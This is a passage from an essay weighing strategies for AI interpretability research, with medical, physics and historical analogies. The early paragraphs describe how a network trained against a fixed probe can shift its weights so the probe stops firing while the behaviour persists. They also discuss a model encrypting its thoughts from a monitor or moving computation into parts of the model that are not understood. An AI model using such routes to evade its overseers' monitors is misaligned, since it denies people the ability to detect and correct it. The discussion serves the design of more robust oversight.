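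In the toy network that scored film reviews, a small change to the weights would be enough to make a probe fail. The network's internal unit *h* is 1 for "not good", the score is *s* = *g* − 2*h*, and the probe detects negated praise when *h* is above ½. Suppose training penalizes the network whenever the probe detects something. Training could then shrink *h* to 0.4 and strengthen its connection to the score from −2 to −5. "Not good" would still score 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1, and every other review would keep its score, but *h* would never be high enough for the probe to detect it. Retraining the probe would produce a new threshold that works. A researcher who understood the circuit wouldn't have been fooled, because the unit would still combine the same two words and reverse the score.

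Larger models can do something similar. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when a model trains against a fixed probe, the probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. As a remedy, it tests continually updating the probe as the model changes. This helps when the signal moves, but it requires correctly labelled examples, which are hard to get for behaviour that a model is concealing.

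The commenter on Gao's post who warned about such hiding thought that it limited how well pragmatic methods could work. Developers can raise that limit somewhat by using a signal to choose between training methods instead of training on it directly, which gives the model less opportunity to adapt. The commenter thought that deep understanding might be harder to evade, even if developers used it in the same way. A good reason to think so is that a network can easily move one signal but can't produce a behaviour without computing it somewhere, and a full account would have to include that computation. Another commenter raised the worst case, in which a model encrypts its thoughts so that a monitor can't read them, though the model would still have to decode them before acting on them.

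The argument depends on researchers understanding nearly all of the model. If they understand 90% of it, the computation could move into the other 10%. Nobody has tested whether deep understanding of a large model is harder to evade, because nobody has that understanding yet.

Medicine offers guidance on this point, unlike steam engines and transistors, because bacteria evolve when doctors use drugs against them. In a British trial of streptomycin in the late 1940s, many tuberculosis patients improved at first, but in most of them the bacteria became resistant. Adding a second drug made resistance much rarer, since a bacterium that survived one drug would usually die from the other. This result supports using several detectors that work in different ways. However, bacteria can't tell a trial from ordinary treatment, so the comparison covers only the effect of training.

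### A deadline, and help in meeting it

Interpretability has a deadline that comes from its object of study, because researchers want to understand AI models before the models become capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Nothing about heat required Boltzmann to finish his theory by 1877, and the date for curing cancer came from a national anniversary. The nearest thing in natural science is an epidemic. Amodei thinks that people can't stop AI's progress but can steer it. Unlike an epidemic, though, AI advances only because people keep building it, so governments and companies could in principle move the deadline.

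Language models can also help with the research on them, which the objects of natural science never could. They already write and test descriptions of neurons and weights. The commenter who defended ambitious interpretability thought a promising agenda should be able to lead somewhere with ten years of effort plus, perhaps, a great deal of AI labour. The benefit of that labour depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose a line of research would take 20 years, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast. The research then takes 3.8 years, including 2 years for the remaining 10%. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the research takes 11 years. AI also speeds up the development of new models, which brings the deadline closer.

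Automation could make the constant replacement of models matter less. If software could analyse a new model in a week, researchers would hardly need their old findings to carry over. Trott considers this objection and replies that a theory of what generalizes would still give researchers a vocabulary for describing the results and a way to measure progress. The genome project would then become more relevant again, because once sequencing became cheap, doctors could read an individual patient's DNA instead of relying on the reference sequence alone.

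Strict tests of the kind Gao wants would also become more valuable, because software can usefully propose thousands of explanations if a test reliably rejects the false ones. A difficulty arises when people don't yet trust the system that writes the explanations. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability and discuss how to combine it with human analysis.

### Understanding can speed up AI

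Potts sees it as a strength of interpretability that its findings improve models. Besides induction heads, he mentions the discovery that image models benefit from a few spare "register" tokens, and studies of how transformers keep track of word order, which helped developers build models that can handle very long texts. He would like more such successes, and advises the field to diversify away from AI safety. For someone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly, these successes also have a downside, because they help it advance.

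A commenter told Richard Ngo that curiosity had driven much of AI's progress, and that they would hesitate to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even within AI safety. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers really were trying to understand thinking, but that deep learning advanced when the field set that aim aside to pursue measurable performance. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. His answer is plausible for the era of very large models, but it doesn't remove the worry, because people can use an understanding of thinking to build better AI, whatever motivated the research.

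Nuclear physics is the most relevant precedent for research that could speed up a dangerous technology. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret, because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Interpretability probably contributes much less to AI's progress than nuclear physics did to the bomb, since developers can improve models by adding data and computing power without understanding them, but nobody has measured its contribution. Research aimed at safety can still contribute to that progress, as work on induction heads did when it influenced the H3 architecture. A safety team could reduce this risk by asking, before it publishes, whether a result would help developers more than auditors.

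### Who chose the examples?

All these comparisons start from cases people remember. People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and the War on Cancer because it failed so publicly.

A list of successes proves little about how often research succeeds. Suppose scientists started 1,000 curiosity-driven projects and 1% of them led to something important. Someone looking for five impressive examples would have about a 97% chance of finding them. If the success rate were 5%, the chance would be almost 100%. The five examples are therefore almost no evidence for one rate over the other. Lists of famous failures are weak evidence for the same reason.

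Each side could also cite lesser-known cases. A pragmatist could point to Lord Kelvin's 1867 theory that atoms are vortices in an invisible fluid, which was elegant but wrong, and which able physicists worked on for about two decades. A defender of basic research could reply with the American programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. It had a clear practical goal and cost about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. The defender could add that mathematicians trying to classify Kelvin's vortices began the systematic study of knots, which biologists later used to describe tangled DNA.

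A fairer comparison would start from a list made before anyone knew the results, as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues did with promising medical papers. Such a list would be short for the choice that divides interpretability researchers, because few fields have tried to understand a single complex object completely.
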